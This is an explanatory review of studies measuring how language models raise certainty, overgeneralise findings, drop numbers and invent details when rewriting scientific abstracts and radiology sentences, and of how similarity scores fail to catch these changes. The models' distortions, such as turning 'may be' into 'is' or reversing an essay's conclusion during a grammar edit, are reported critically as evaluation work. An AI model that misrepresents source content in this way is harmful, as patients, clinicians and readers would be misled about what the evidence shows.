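The scientific part of the experiment used 397 single-sentence findings from SPICED, a dataset that pairs findings in papers with sentences about them in the news. The medical part used 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge such as "suggests". Five models paraphrased every sentence: GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They also rewrote the scientific findings as a New York Times journalist would and simplified the radiology sentences for patients.

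Suppose *c*(*x*) is the certainty that a text *x* expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a source *x*ₒ and a model's rewrite *x*_M, the change in certainty is:

$$\delta(x_o,x_M)=c(x_M)-c(x_o)$$

Certainty distortion, or CD, is then the share of pairs in a dataset *D* for which this change is not zero:

$$\text{CD}(D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x_o,x_M)\sim D}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\delta(x_o,x_M)\neq 0}\right]$$

The bold 1 equals one when certainty changed and zero when it didn't, so its average is the proportion of cases in which certainty changed. A slight change counts as much as a drastic one, so the average doesn't measure how large the changes were.

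Scoring each text separately worked poorly. One BERT-based classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested the importance" of a disease process, and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. The first score was already so close to the maximum that the score for the stronger wording could hardly be higher.

Belem and colleagues therefore had a language-model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compare each original with its rewrite. They labelled the texts A and B without indicating which was the original. The judge chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No clear difference" in the middle. Because the order of the texts can affect such a judge's answer, the researchers ran each comparison twice, once in each order. If both answers favoured the same text but differed in strength, they used the weaker one. If the answers contradicted each other, they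 reported the pair separately as inconsistent. This happened with 7.3 to 12.6 percent of the scientific paraphrases and 10.1 to 18.1 percent of the news rewrites.

In a preliminary test, the judge, using an earlier version of its instructions, recognised 99 of 100 planted decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 planted increases. It was less reliable on 100 pairs written to express equal certainty, where it called 62 ties, found a change in 13 and was inconsistent on 25. A measured rate of 12 or 13 percent could therefore be mostly false alarms, but the rates for scientific findings are much higher.

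### How often the rewrites changed certainty

The table gives results for the scientific findings, in percent. The last two columns are averages over the two tasks.

| Model | Paraphrases changed | News rewrites changed | Certainty raised | Certainty lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 19.0 | 21.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 37.5 | 24.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 42.9 | 24.8 |
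| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 33.4 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 33.5 | 33.1 |

Every model changed the certainty of more than a third of the findings it paraphrased. Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Llama raised and lowered it about equally often, and GPT-5.4 nano lowered it slightly more often than it raised it.

The changes usually involve a few words. Gemini changed a finding that the happiness from having a child "may be" strongest the first time to say that it "is" strongest. Where a source used "appears to be" to describe the significance of factors in antibiotic prescribing, Claude wrote that they heavily influence the decision. Some findings that were already confident also became stronger, as when Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

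The instructions may have contributed to the high rate for paraphrases. The prompt for scientific findings included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, so a model that followed it had to replace each hedge, and few hedges have exact synonyms. Asking a model only to fix the grammar might produce fewer changes. The prompt for paraphrasing radiology sentences had no such instruction, and the rates there were lower, between 24.3 and 38.3 percent. For simplified radiology sentences, they were between 12.5 and 26.8 percent. Belem and colleagues explain the gap differently. Training data probably contain many general scientific claims, so models may fall back on familiar phrasings, whereas they have no prior information about an individual patient's X-ray.

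In the radiology sentences, four of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as they lowered it. The fifth, Llama, lowered it in 19.9 percent of cases and raised it in 12.3 percent.

A model could appear biased towards confidence simply because its sources were heavily hedged, since a tentative sentence has more room to gain certainty than to lose it. To test this, the researchers ranked the source sentences by certainty and split them into low and high groups of equal size. All models except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75 percent of the tentative scientific findings, but lowered the certainty of only 20 to 50 percent of the confident ones. The mix of sources therefore doesn't fully explain the imbalance, although Llama again lowered the certainty of confident sentences at least as often as it raised the certainty of tentative ones.

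Shortening doesn't fully explain the changes either. Among news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models still raised certainty in about 45 to 55 percent of cases.

Belem and colleagues define certainty distortion as a change in certainty that leaves the semantic content intact, but many rewrites change both. One source sentence described experiments in which the water-repelling properties of a cell channel's pore were "correlated with" its activation. In Gemini's news version, altering those properties "directly dictates" how the channels open and close. This turned a correlation into a causal claim and stated it with certainty. Qwen added a closing phrase about new hope for advanced therapies to its version of a study on regrowing tissue after amputation.

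The pattern also appeared in whole abstracts. The models paraphrased 500 abstracts from five disciplines in the life and social sciences and summarised each in one sentence. The judge matched the claims in each rewrite to those in the abstract and compared their certainty. Certainty changed in 15.0 to 24.8 percent of the matched claims, and increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. These rates are per claim, so an abstract with several claims is more likely to contain at least one change. The rates were 2 to 5 percent for full radiology reports. Nobody has compared the judge's ratings of whole documents with independent human ratings, so these figures are more tentative than those for single sentences.

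### How human science writers compare

Human science writers also change how certain findings sound. Earlier studies that Belem and colleagues cite, including work on health news by Petroc Sumner and colleagues, suggest that the media inflate around 30 percent of the scientific findings they report. However, an article on a large University of Michigan School of Information study (UMSI, 2022) reports that journalists tend to temper scientific claims rather than exaggerate them. These results are compatible if journalists inflate a substantial minority of findings and tone down a larger number.

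The researchers applied the same judge to human-written news sentences about the same findings, taken from SPICED. The judge flagged changed certainty in 23.9 percent of these sentences, compared with 44.3 to 75.3 percent of the models' news rewrites. If the models were only imitating the average news story, their rates should have been closer to the human one.

But the comparison isn't controlled. The journalists wrote for real readers and could draw on the whole paper and perhaps an interview, whereas the models were given one sentence and told to sound like The New York Times. The selection of sentences may also favour the journalists, because the experiment used only pairs that scored high for matching information. This excluded the news sentences that strayed furthest from the paper, while the model rewrites weren't filtered this way.

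Science journalism seems to have shaped the models' wording. Claude and Gemini often opened with phrases like "Scientists have discovered", which present a result as established. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the researchers' voice, with phrases such as "We find", and had the lowest rate of change.

### What the similarity scores registered

Average similarity between source and rewrite stayed high in every task, and Belem and colleagues conclude that the rewrites remained close in meaning to their sources. Yet up to three-quarters of a model's news rewrites changed in certainty, and a user who checked only semantic similarity would have seen no general warning of this.

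Sentences with deliberately altered certainty give a more exact measure of the problem. To test their judge, the researchers had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro make 400 other scientific findings more or less certain with as few changes as possible. The median edit took two word changes to make a finding more certain and three or four to make it less certain. The researchers then computed the cosine similarity between each original and its edited version, using a compact sentence encoder called mdbr-leaf-mt.

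The median similarity score was close to 1 for both kinds of edit. Only 6 of the 796 pairs with lowered certainty and 10 of the 796 with raised certainty scored below 0.9, so a check with that cutoff would have passed 99 percent of these altered findings. Several of the low scores came from short sentences, such as "It thus does not fit our definition", where an added "may" makes up more of the text. The same edit lowers the score less in a longer text.

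The researchers took the high scores as evidence that the edits preserved meaning, and removed the few low-scoring pairs before testing the judge. This is reasonable if certainty is separate from meaning, as their definition assumes. But someone who relied on the score in the same way to approve a paraphrase of a medical finding could miss a change in how certain the finding is.

### Repeated rewriting

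People often pass a text through a model more than once, for example to shorten it after polishing it. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original.

For scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase, and the rates then levelled off. For radiology sentences, the share with raised certainty kept growing, generally by 13 to 20 percentage points. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20 percent after one paraphrase to 40 percent after five. The share with lowered certainty hardly changed and stayed under 15 percent for every model except Llama.

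Each step can be small enough to look harmless. In one chain, small pools of fluid that "could be" around the lungs became fluid that "may be present", and then fluid that is present. In another, an opaque area on the X-ray first "could represent an early pneumonia", then suggested an infiltrate, and later "evidenced" one. Each version is close to the one before it, so a check that compared only neighbouring versions would be even less likely to detect the distortion.

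Average similarity to the original source stayed high and fairly stable across all five rounds, for both medical and scientific sentences. Comparing each version with the source therefore didn't reveal the accumulating error, which had doubled in frequency for one model.

The two domains may differ because radiology sentences contain more hedges to lose. The researchers counted 4.84 hedging expressions per 100 words in the medical sources and 1.54 in the scientific ones. They treat these counts as a description of the texts and do not claim to have proved the cause.

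### Prompts, settings and larger models

Asking the model to preserve certainty helped only partly. The researchers added three instructions in turn to the prompts for scientific findings, telling the model to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, certainty changed in an average of 40.1 percent of paraphrases, down from 50.6 percent, and 41.9 percent of news rewrites, down from 64.3 percent.

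The first two instructions reduced increases and decreases in certainty by similar proportions, so the models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Only the instruction about certainty made the two roughly equal. This removes most of the average bias, but about 40 percent of the sentences are still either more certain or less certain than their sources. The balance across the dataset therefore does little to help a reader who relies on one paraphrase.

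Distortion became 9 to 20 percent more common when the researchers turned off random sampling, so that the model always chose its most likely next word. Random variation in the output therefore did not cause the distortion. Most of the additional changes made claims more confident, so a laboratory that uses this setting to get repeatable results could end up with more overconfident text.

Larger models did better in some families. On news rewriting, the rate fell from 74.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7 for Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate was 69.5 percent, against 75.3 for the smaller Gemini. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than its nano version, at 46.1 percent, but it mostly made findings sound more tentative, raising certainty in only 15.1 percent of cases. On medical paraphrases, size made no consistent difference. All of these models have successors,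 whose rates may differ.

It is still unknown why models tend to make claims sound more confident. If they strengthened the claims they already believed, their beliefs should predict the direction of the change, but the researchers found almost no relationship (a rank correlation of about −0.1). They suggest that models may instead learn the conventions of each kind of writing, or that the later stages of training may reward answers that sound decisive, but their experiments don't test either explanation.

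### Findings that turn into general claims

A rewrite can also keep a finding's certainty but apply the finding too widely. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined this in nearly 5,000 research summaries written by language models. Grawitch, who describes and criticises the study in the blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, reports that they counted three kinds of change as overgeneralisation. The examples below are Grawitch's.

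| Change | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity disappears | 23% of participants reported X. | People report X. |
| The past tense becomes the present | Participants reported lower anxiety after the intervention. | The intervention reduces anxiety. |
| A description becomes advice | The results suggest relevance for clinical practice. | Clinicians should use this intervention. |

Many widely used models broadened claims in these ways, even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and newer models appeared especially likely to do so. For some full-length medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a research digest for doctors. The models' summaries were substantially more likely to contain broad generalisations.

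A summary can make any of these changes and still stay on topic. The second example in the table keeps the treatment and the outcome but omits who was studied and that they reported their own anxiety. It also presents a sequence of events as cause and effect. A similarity score doesn't measure whether the study justifies extending the result to people who weren't in it.

Grawitch accepts that the models depart from the wording of their sources but doubts that all of these departures are errors. Most of the abstracts came from elite medical journals, where authors write briefly and defensively. Any summary that explains a result more freely than such an abstract will count as an overgeneralisation, even if most readers would make the same inference. Scientists interpret their results much more freely in discussion sections, where they are expected to do so and to connect their results to other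 work. On this view, a summary should do some of this interpreting too, and the study measures how closely models follow a text, not whether they mislead readers.

The objection is strongest where the model had only an abstract, because the full paper might support the broader claim well. Counting that claim as a distortion then depends on treating the abstract as the whole source. But the model had no evidence of what the rest of the paper supports. A broader claim that turns out to be true is still unsupported by the model's input, as were the correct additions that Maynez and colleagues found in news summaries.

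The comparison with Journal Watch is harder to dismiss in this way, because its writers also summarise for readers who want to know what a result means in practice, yet they generalised less than the models did. Grawitch replies that these summaries are a narrow genre, aimed at clinicians. The comparison still shows that summarising doesn't require broad generalisation, though writers for a general audience might generalise more than these experts.

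Grawitch also ran the study's three prompts on the study's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and didn't reliably get the same generalisations. Grawitch acknowledges that a test on one article is only anecdotal evidence.

A fair count would separate the three changes in the table, because the source can justify some more than others. Changing the past tense to the present is sometimes a reasonable inference, for instance when a large trial confirms earlier ones. Dropping "23% of" removes a number the reader can't recover. Advice to clinicians depends on costs, side effects and alternatives, which a single result rarely covers.

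### Is a changed hedge a factual error?

People also disagree about whether a hedge is part of a claim or only part of the text's tone. If it is only tone, a paraphrase can change it and still report the same facts. Kaliutau's test is whether the rewrite rules out a situation that the source permits, and it supports treating a lost hedge as a change to the claim. If the source says "the mutation may cause hearing loss," it is possible that the mutation doesn't, and the rewrite "the mutation causes hearing loss" rules that out.

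Wu, Ho and colleagues faced this choice when they wrote instructions for annotators. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), they tested whether rewording a scientific claim affects how models check it against a table or figure. They needed to know which rewordings had preserved the meaning, so they asked four language-technology researchers, all of them co-authors, to compare originals with rewrites. The instructions included these examples:

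| Original | Rewrite | Same factual meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| A is 20% better than B | A is approximately 20% better than B | No |
| our method is 20% better | our fantastic method is 20% better | Yes |
| consistently outperforms | arguably outperforms | Yes |

The first answer was given because "approximately" widens the range of values that would make the claim true. In the last answer, "arguably" counts as a shift in tone. For difficult cases, the instructions recommended asking whether any possible evidence would support one version but not the other. This test is much like Kaliutau's, except that it works in both directions.

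The third example, which changes "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms", seems to fail that test. If a method wins on seven of ten datasets and loses on three, someone could reasonably write that it "arguably outperforms" its rival, but not that it "consistently" does. The rewrite adds a hedge and also removes a claim about how regularly the method wins. Even instructions written to separate tone from fact can therefore misclassify a factual change as a change in tone.

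The annotators found that 81.8 percent of the rewrites kept the original meaning. The figure was 78.1 percent for claims reworded in a cautious tone and 74.5 percent for claims reworded to impress reviewers. One annotator reported a change in meaning in 4.7 percent of cases and another in 32.7 percent, but different annotators saw different claims, which could explain some of the gap.

Two measures of agreement gave very different impressions of the same ratings. Both compare the observed agreement *P*ₒ with the agreement *P*ₑ expected by chance:

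$$\text{agreement beyond chance}=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

When two people rated the same claim, they agreed 78.9 percent of the time, and 83 percent of all ratings were "same meaning". Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, estimates chance agreement as the probability that two people answering at random at these rates would pick the same answer. That probability is 0.83² + 0.17², or about 0.72, which gives a kappa of only 0.25. Gwet's AC1, which is designed for lopsided ratings like these, estimates chance agreement as 2 × 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.28, which gives a score of 0.71. Wu and colleagues conclude that the annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed.

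Belem and colleagues found similar disagreement about certainty itself. They recruited 138 people with at least an undergraduate degree to compare 240 pairs, and excluded nine of them after quality checks. The remaining 129 gave about eleven ratings per pair. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was about 0.25:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, so an alpha of 0.25 means that people disagreed about three-quarters as much as they would have by guessing. The judge matched the group's average better than a typical annotator did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.34. This supports using the judge in place of one rater, but any single verdict may still be wrong.

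People agree much more when the change is obvious. Three of the researchers also rated 150 of the sentences with planted changes, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was about 0.74 when certainty had risen or fallen but only 0.22 when it was meant to stay the same. People disagree mostly about small differences, such as "may serve as" in place of "could function as".

Small differences also make up most of the measured distortion. The table shows how the rate for news rewrites varies with how a change is defined and detected. Each row gives the lowest and highest rates, in percent, among the same five models.

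| What counts as a change in certainty | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference the judge reports | 44.3 | 75.3 |
| Any difference according to a BERT-based classifier that scores each text alone | 28.7 | 41.8 |
| Only differences the judge calls clear | 4.3 | 15.6 |

Under the strictest definition, the share of news rewrites affected falls from about half or more to between one in twenty-three and one in six. For every model, the judge rated at least 64 percent of the changes as slight. The strict count may be somewhat too low, because a change counted only if the judge answered "clearly" with the texts in both orders. The classifier's rates may also be too low, since it tends to miss increases. Four of the five models still made 1.4 to 1.8 times as many clear increases in confidence as clear decreases, so the lean towards confidence doesn't depend on counting marginal cases.

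A source that states a finding firmly arguably supports a hedged version of it, so someone who counts only unsupported claims would leave out decreases in certainty. For the scientific findings, leaving them out cuts the average rate over both tasks from 41–68 percent to 19–43 percent. Cosine similarity can't distinguish decreases from increases because it is symmetric.

Models that check claims respond to hedges even when people consider the facts unchanged. Wu and colleagues paired each claim with a table or figure that supported it and an altered one that refuted it. Eleven models judged every combination ten times. Rewriting a claim in a cautious tone made all eleven more likely to accept it when shown the refuting evidence, by 2.4 to 9.0 percentage points. Inserting a single cautious word such as "roughly" or "seemingly" raised acceptance less, by 1.4 to 3.7 points.

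A checker should behave this way if the hedge is part of the claim, because a weaker claim is harder to refute. In one model, the effect remained after the researchers excluded rewrites with a hedge directly before a number or comparison. However, most verdicts stayed the same because the models were usually too confident for such small shifts to change them.

Belem and colleagues point out that the acceptable amount of change depends on what the rewrite is for. An editor of a popular science page may accept "shows" in place of "suggests", but a hospital that simplifies X-ray reports has reason to count even a slight increase in certainty, especially if the text will go through a model again.

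## Large sets of rewritten abstracts: high similarity, missing details and false alarms

A program can also check a rewrite without embeddings, by listing the numbers and names in the source and counting how many reappear. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, applied both kinds of check to 91,953 rewritten abstracts. The rewrites had high cosine similarity to their sources, but in one model's rewrites of abstracts that contained numbers, an average of 37 percent of the numbers were missing.

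Nakajima and Mizuno mainly study software that detects machine-written papers, and they ran these checks to see whether their test texts had kept their content. They took 4,000 abstracts published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2009 and 2018, split equally among the health, life, physical and social sciences. Twenty-three model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrote each abstract by reducing it to bullet points, then expanding those into a paragraph of at most 250 words for general readers. The models didn't see the original during the second step, so a detail missing from the bullet points could return only if the model guessed it or had memorized the paper in training.

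The average cosine similarity between original and rewrite ranged from 0.899 to 0.946, depending on the version, compared with 0.109 for 1,000 random pairs of different abstracts. The rewrites clearly stayed on topic, but random pairs are a weak comparison because the journal covers many fields and two random abstracts rarely share a subject. Pairs of abstracts on the same subject with opposite results would be a much harder test.

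### Counting numbers and names

For a source with a set of numbers *N*ₛ and a rewrite with a set *N*ᵣ, the share of numbers kept is:

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{|N_s\cap N_r|}{|N_s|}$$

Nakajima and Mizuno applied the same formula to capitalised terms, a rough proxy for names and technical terms. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the 23 versions.

| Measure | Lowest average | Highest average |
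|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.899 (GPT-5) | 0.946 (Muse-Glimmer and Qwen2.5) |
| Share of numbers kept | 0.748 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 0.904 (Muse-Glimmer) |
| Share of capitalised terms kept | 0.704 (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 0.870 (Qwen2.5) |
| Length relative to the original | 0.901 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 1.361 (Qwen3.8) |

The averages for numbers look better than they should, because an abstract without any numbers automatically gets a 1. About 32.3 percent of the abstracts have none. If *m* is the overall average and *a* is the share of abstracts without numbers, the average for the others is:

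$$x=\frac{m-a}{1-a}$$

This gives about 0.63 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for Muse-Glimmer. The same correction for capitalised terms gives about 0.66 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.85 for Qwen2.5.

The medians make the rewrites look even better. For every version, the median share of numbers kept was 1, meaning that at least half of the rewrites kept every number. But 32.3 percent of the abstracts had no numbers and counted as keeping them all, so a version could reach a median of 1 even if only about 26 percent of the rewrites of abstracts with numbers kept them all.

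The median also doesn't show how low the other scores were. At least half of Llama 4 Maverick's rewrites scored 1, but the overall average was 0.748, so the rest must have averaged less than 0.5. This means that when the model lost any numbers from an abstract, it lost more than half of them on average. A typical abstract with numbers had only two different ones, so this often means losing one or both.

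Cosine similarity would be a poor way to find the model that lost the most details. GPT-5 had the lowest similarity, but Llama 4 Maverick lost the most numbers and GPT-5.6 Terra lost the most names. The measures agree in part, since Muse-Glimmer lost the fewest numbers and tied for the highest similarity.

A writer addressing general readers may reasonably leave out a measurement, and the instructions didn't ask the models to keep every figure, so a lost number isn't necessarily a distortion. But shortening can't explain all the losses, because 63.7 percent of the rewrites were longer than their originals. Some of the added text was background. For example, one rewrite explained that the hippocampus is "a brain region critical for learning and memory".

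The counts also produce false alarms because they require an exact match. A rewrite that changes 0.37 to 37%, or 3 to "three", appears to have lost a number, and one that replaces *Drosophila* with "fruit fly" would count as having lost a name.

The source sentence in the invented drug A example contains the numbers 412 and 4. If a rewrite changes only the 4 to 14, the share of numbers kept falls to 0.5. None of the automated metrics that Guo and colleagues tested in APPLS detected changed numbers, but an exact count should catch most of them. However, the share stays at 1 if the rewrite keeps both numbers but says that the drug raises blood pressure or swaps the drug with the placebo.

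A low share can't distinguish a missing number from a wrong one. A second count, of numbers that appear only in the rewrite, would help:

$$\text{share new}=\frac{|N_r\setminus N_s|}{|N_r|}$$

Dropping "by 4 mmHg" leaves this share at 0, while changing 4 to 14 raises it to 0.5. Nakajima and Mizuno measured only what the rewrites kept, so their figures don't cover invented numbers.

### What two readers noticed

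Nakajima and a research assistant also read 80 rewrites beside their originals, without knowing which model had written each one. GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick had each rewritten the same 40 abstracts. The two readers separately noted recurring patterns, and Nakajima later grouped their notes on content into 11 types. The table shows five examples, and its last column applies the definitions of the two published counts to each.

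| Type of change | Example | Would the counts detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped detail | The name of a laboratory method, "Amino acid-coded mass tagging (AACT)", is missing. | Yes |
| Altered content | A finding about Eurasians becomes one about "Europeans and East Asians". | Only if "Eurasians" appears nowhere else in the rewrite |
| Added content | The rewrite describes a titration procedure that the original doesn't mention. | No |
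| Added significance | A new closing clause credits the study with "shedding new light" on human migration. | No |
| Removed hedge | An increase that the original qualified with "weakly" loses the qualifier. | No |

The altered finding leaves out other Eurasians, such as South Asians, which would mislead readers about which populations it covers. Dropping "weakly" may remove more than a hedge, because the word could describe the size of the increase as well as the scientists' confidence in it.

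The two-step method may have led the model to invent the titration procedure. A model that expands a short list of points into a full abstract has to add material, and a plausible laboratory step is easy to generate. A model given the original might invent less.

Both readers independently noted dropped details, changes of notation and abbreviations that the rewrite never explained. Only one reader noted each of the other patterns, including altered content, added significance and removed hedges. Nakajima and Mizuno state that the reading isn't an estimate of how often rewrites alter the substance of an abstract. The sample may not be typical, since GPT-5 had the lowest average similarity of the 23 versions and Llama 4 Maverick kept the fewest numbers. Belem and colleagues' measurements are a better guide to how often certainty changes.

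### A question about topic

Similarity scores are better suited to questions about topic. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, asked whether grant proposals written with a language model resemble recently funded work more closely. For each grant abstract with embedding *x*, they calculated the average semantic gap between it and the *n* grants that the same agency had funded the year before, with embeddings *g*₁ to *g*ₙ:

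$$d(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-\cos(x,g_i)\bigr)$$

They ranked the grants in each year by this distance. Abstracts with more signs of model use tended to be closer to earlier grants. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of model use corresponded to a drop in the ranking of about 5 percentile points for US National Science Foundation awards and about 4 points for National Institutes of Health awards.

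To test whether models produced this pattern simply by making all abstracts sound alike, Qian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 6,000 abstracts of grants that began in 2021, again via bullet points. They embedded both versions with SPECTER2, an encoder for scientific texts. The average distance from earlier grants was nearly the same before and after rewriting, so a change of style alone probably doesn't explain the pattern.

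Qian and colleagues didn't check the rewrites for errors. They assumed that the scientific content had been kept, because the prompt was designed to preserve it. Small errors hardly matter for their purpose, since a project on diabetes remains close to other diabetes projects even if the rewrite gets a dose wrong or drops a "may".

The same result would be weak evidence that the rewrites were accurate. If all embeddings have length 1 and *ḡ* is the average embedding of the earlier grants, the formula simplifies to:

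$$d(x)=1-x\cdot\bar g$$

The distance therefore depends only on how far *x* points along *ḡ*. An abstract's embedding can move a long way at right angles to *ḡ* without changing the distance. Movement along *ḡ* can also cancel out in the average over 6,000 abstracts if some move closer and others move away. Two proposals, one to test whether a drug raises blood pressure and the other to test whether it lowers it, could be equally far from last year's grants.

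### The same finding with a low score

A low score can also mislead, because people can report the same finding in very different words. Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, found an example while building SPICED, the dataset that Belem and colleagues later used. One sentence, from a paper, described a drone as a "lower-impact solution" than a vehicle for carrying a single package over a similar distance. The other, from a news item, told readers who had forgotten an ingredient for dinner that having the shop send it by drone is much better than driving there. The two sentences had a cosine similarity of only 0.41, but Wright and colleagues judged that they report the same finding.

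A check with a cutoff of 0.8 would reject the news sentence, mostly because of its everyday setting. But the sentence does broaden the paper's claim from "lower-impact" to "much better". A drone could have a lower impact and still be slower or more expensive.

The drone pair came from a pilot test in which two of the researchers labelled 400 pairs of sentences as matching or not, with 20 pairs taken from each 0.05 interval of cosine similarity. Few pairs matched below 0.65, many matched above 0.8, and almost all matched above 0.9. The score was therefore a useful guide overall, and a match at 0.41 was unusual.

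Those results don't apply directly to rewrites by a language model. The pilot paired any finding in a paper with any finding in a news story about it, so most candidate pairs had little in common. A model asked to paraphrase a finding starts from that finding, so a low score is more likely to reflect new wording.

For most of the final dataset, people with at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant field rated the similarity of the information in two findings from 1 (completely different) to 5 (completely the same). In one pair, the paper's sentence argued that its results for erythritol, a sugar alcohol, were consistent and biologically plausible. The news sentence reported that young adults who gained fat around the waist had started with 15 times higher blood levels of erythritol than those who didn't. The pair had a cosine similarity of 0.88 and a rating of 1. Scores from the encoder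 that Nakajima and Mizuno used had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings, and further training on SPICED raised the correlation only to about 0.76.

A rating of 5 doesn't mean that the news sentence is accurate, because the instructions allow changes in certainty or strength at that level. In their example, one sentence states that eating too much sugar "leads to diabetes" and the other that a link between the two is likely. This rule is reasonable for finding news about a particular result, but a model trained on these ratings would learn to ignore some of the distortions that matter in a rewrite.

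Wright and colleagues also labelled 2,400 of the 6,000 pairs automatically, giving a 5 to any pair with a cosine above 0.9 and a lexical overlap above 0.5. The reversed finding about drug A has an overlap of 0.89, so it would count as identical to the original if its cosine were above 0.9. In news stories, sentences this close are usually copies, and one with a single reversed word is probably rare. The rule would be unsafe for screening rewrites, where the check is supposed to find such errors.

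### Large shifts after small edits

Researchers sometimes interpret a large shift between embeddings as a change of meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Each student had revised the essay after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts to three language models with various instructions and plotted the embeddings before and after revision. The models' revisions moved the essays further than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in the same direction. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models significantly change the meaning of a text even when asked only to correct its grammar.

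The shift depended heavily on what the models received. With one encoder, the grammar instruction alone produced shifts of 0.010 to 0.013. When two of the models also received the expert's feedback, the shifts were about three times as large, at 0.033 and 0.042. That feedback covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model that followed it was correcting more than grammar.

The largest shifts came from other instructions. With a different encoder, "minimal" edits with feedback produced shifts of 0.225 to 0.312, compared with 0.039 and 0.051 for grammar edits. But the instruction for a minimal edit was to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, so a model could replace nearly every sentence and still comply.

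Much of the movement could be due to style. All the essays are about self-driving cars, so they vary less in topic than a mixed collection would, and style may account for more of the variation in the plot. The models' general revisions cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and increased adjectives by 57 to 90 percent. The essays would move in a common direction if they all became more formal and impersonal, or if they all became more favourable to self-driving cars, and the embeddings alone can't separate these two effects.

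The students' smaller embedding shifts don't show that they changed less of the content. In one published example, a student added an argument that the cars might malfunction and concluded that the technology might be less successful than projected. The student kept most of the original wording, which tends to keep a text's embedding close to the original's.

Reading the essays gives stronger evidence. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars don't outweigh the disadvantages and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit kept much of the wording but reversed the comparison, saying that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits. It also made the conclusion more certain by removing "perhaps". Claude had the smallest shift of the three models when asked to correct grammar without feedback, so the size of the shift would have been a poor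 guide to this error.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. A language-model judge rated essays by heavy users of a model as neutral 68.9 percent more often than essays by people without access to one. The heavy users had the model write much of their essay, so this result doesn't measure the effect of grammar corrections. Participants with access to the model chose how much to use it, so those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

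Researchers could measure how far style alone can move an embedding by looking only at rewrites that readers had confirmed kept every claim. Counting the essays whose conclusions changed would be a more direct test, and wouldn't need embeddings.

### High similarity as evidence of retained content

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, used embeddings to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish or rephrase human texts, including 1,000 research abstracts from computer science and 1,000 stories from Reddit. They report that the models made writing styles more uniform but kept the core content. Their main evidence that the content was kept is that 87 percent of the cosine similarities between originals and rewrites were above 0.95.

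They didn't compare these scores with those of unrelated texts, reasoning that each original serves as the baseline for its own rewrite. Nakajima and Mizuno's random pairs show why such a comparison helps. Without it, a reader can't tell how far 0.95 is above that encoder's typical score for unrelated texts.

Sourati and colleagues also ran a small human check, in which four of them rated 20 pairs of Reddit texts from 1 (mostly different information) to 3 (only minor differences). The average was 2.97. The top rating allows minor differences, so a rewrite could drop a "may" and still receive a 3. The pairs were also creative stories, which have no study to misreport, and nobody rated the research abstracts this way.

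Twenty pairs are too few to rule out serious errors even in the stories. If a share *p* of all rewrites contained a serious error, the chance of finding none in 20 random pairs would be (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is still 5 percent when *p* is about 0.14. So finding no serious errors in 20 pairs would be compatible with one in about every seven rewrites.

These gaps hardly affect the study's main result, which concerns style. The variance in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent across datasets and models, and a few wrong numbers or missing hedges wouldn't produce a change that large. The claim about content also stands if "core content" means the general subject, but it gives little assurance that a polished abstract still reports the same result.

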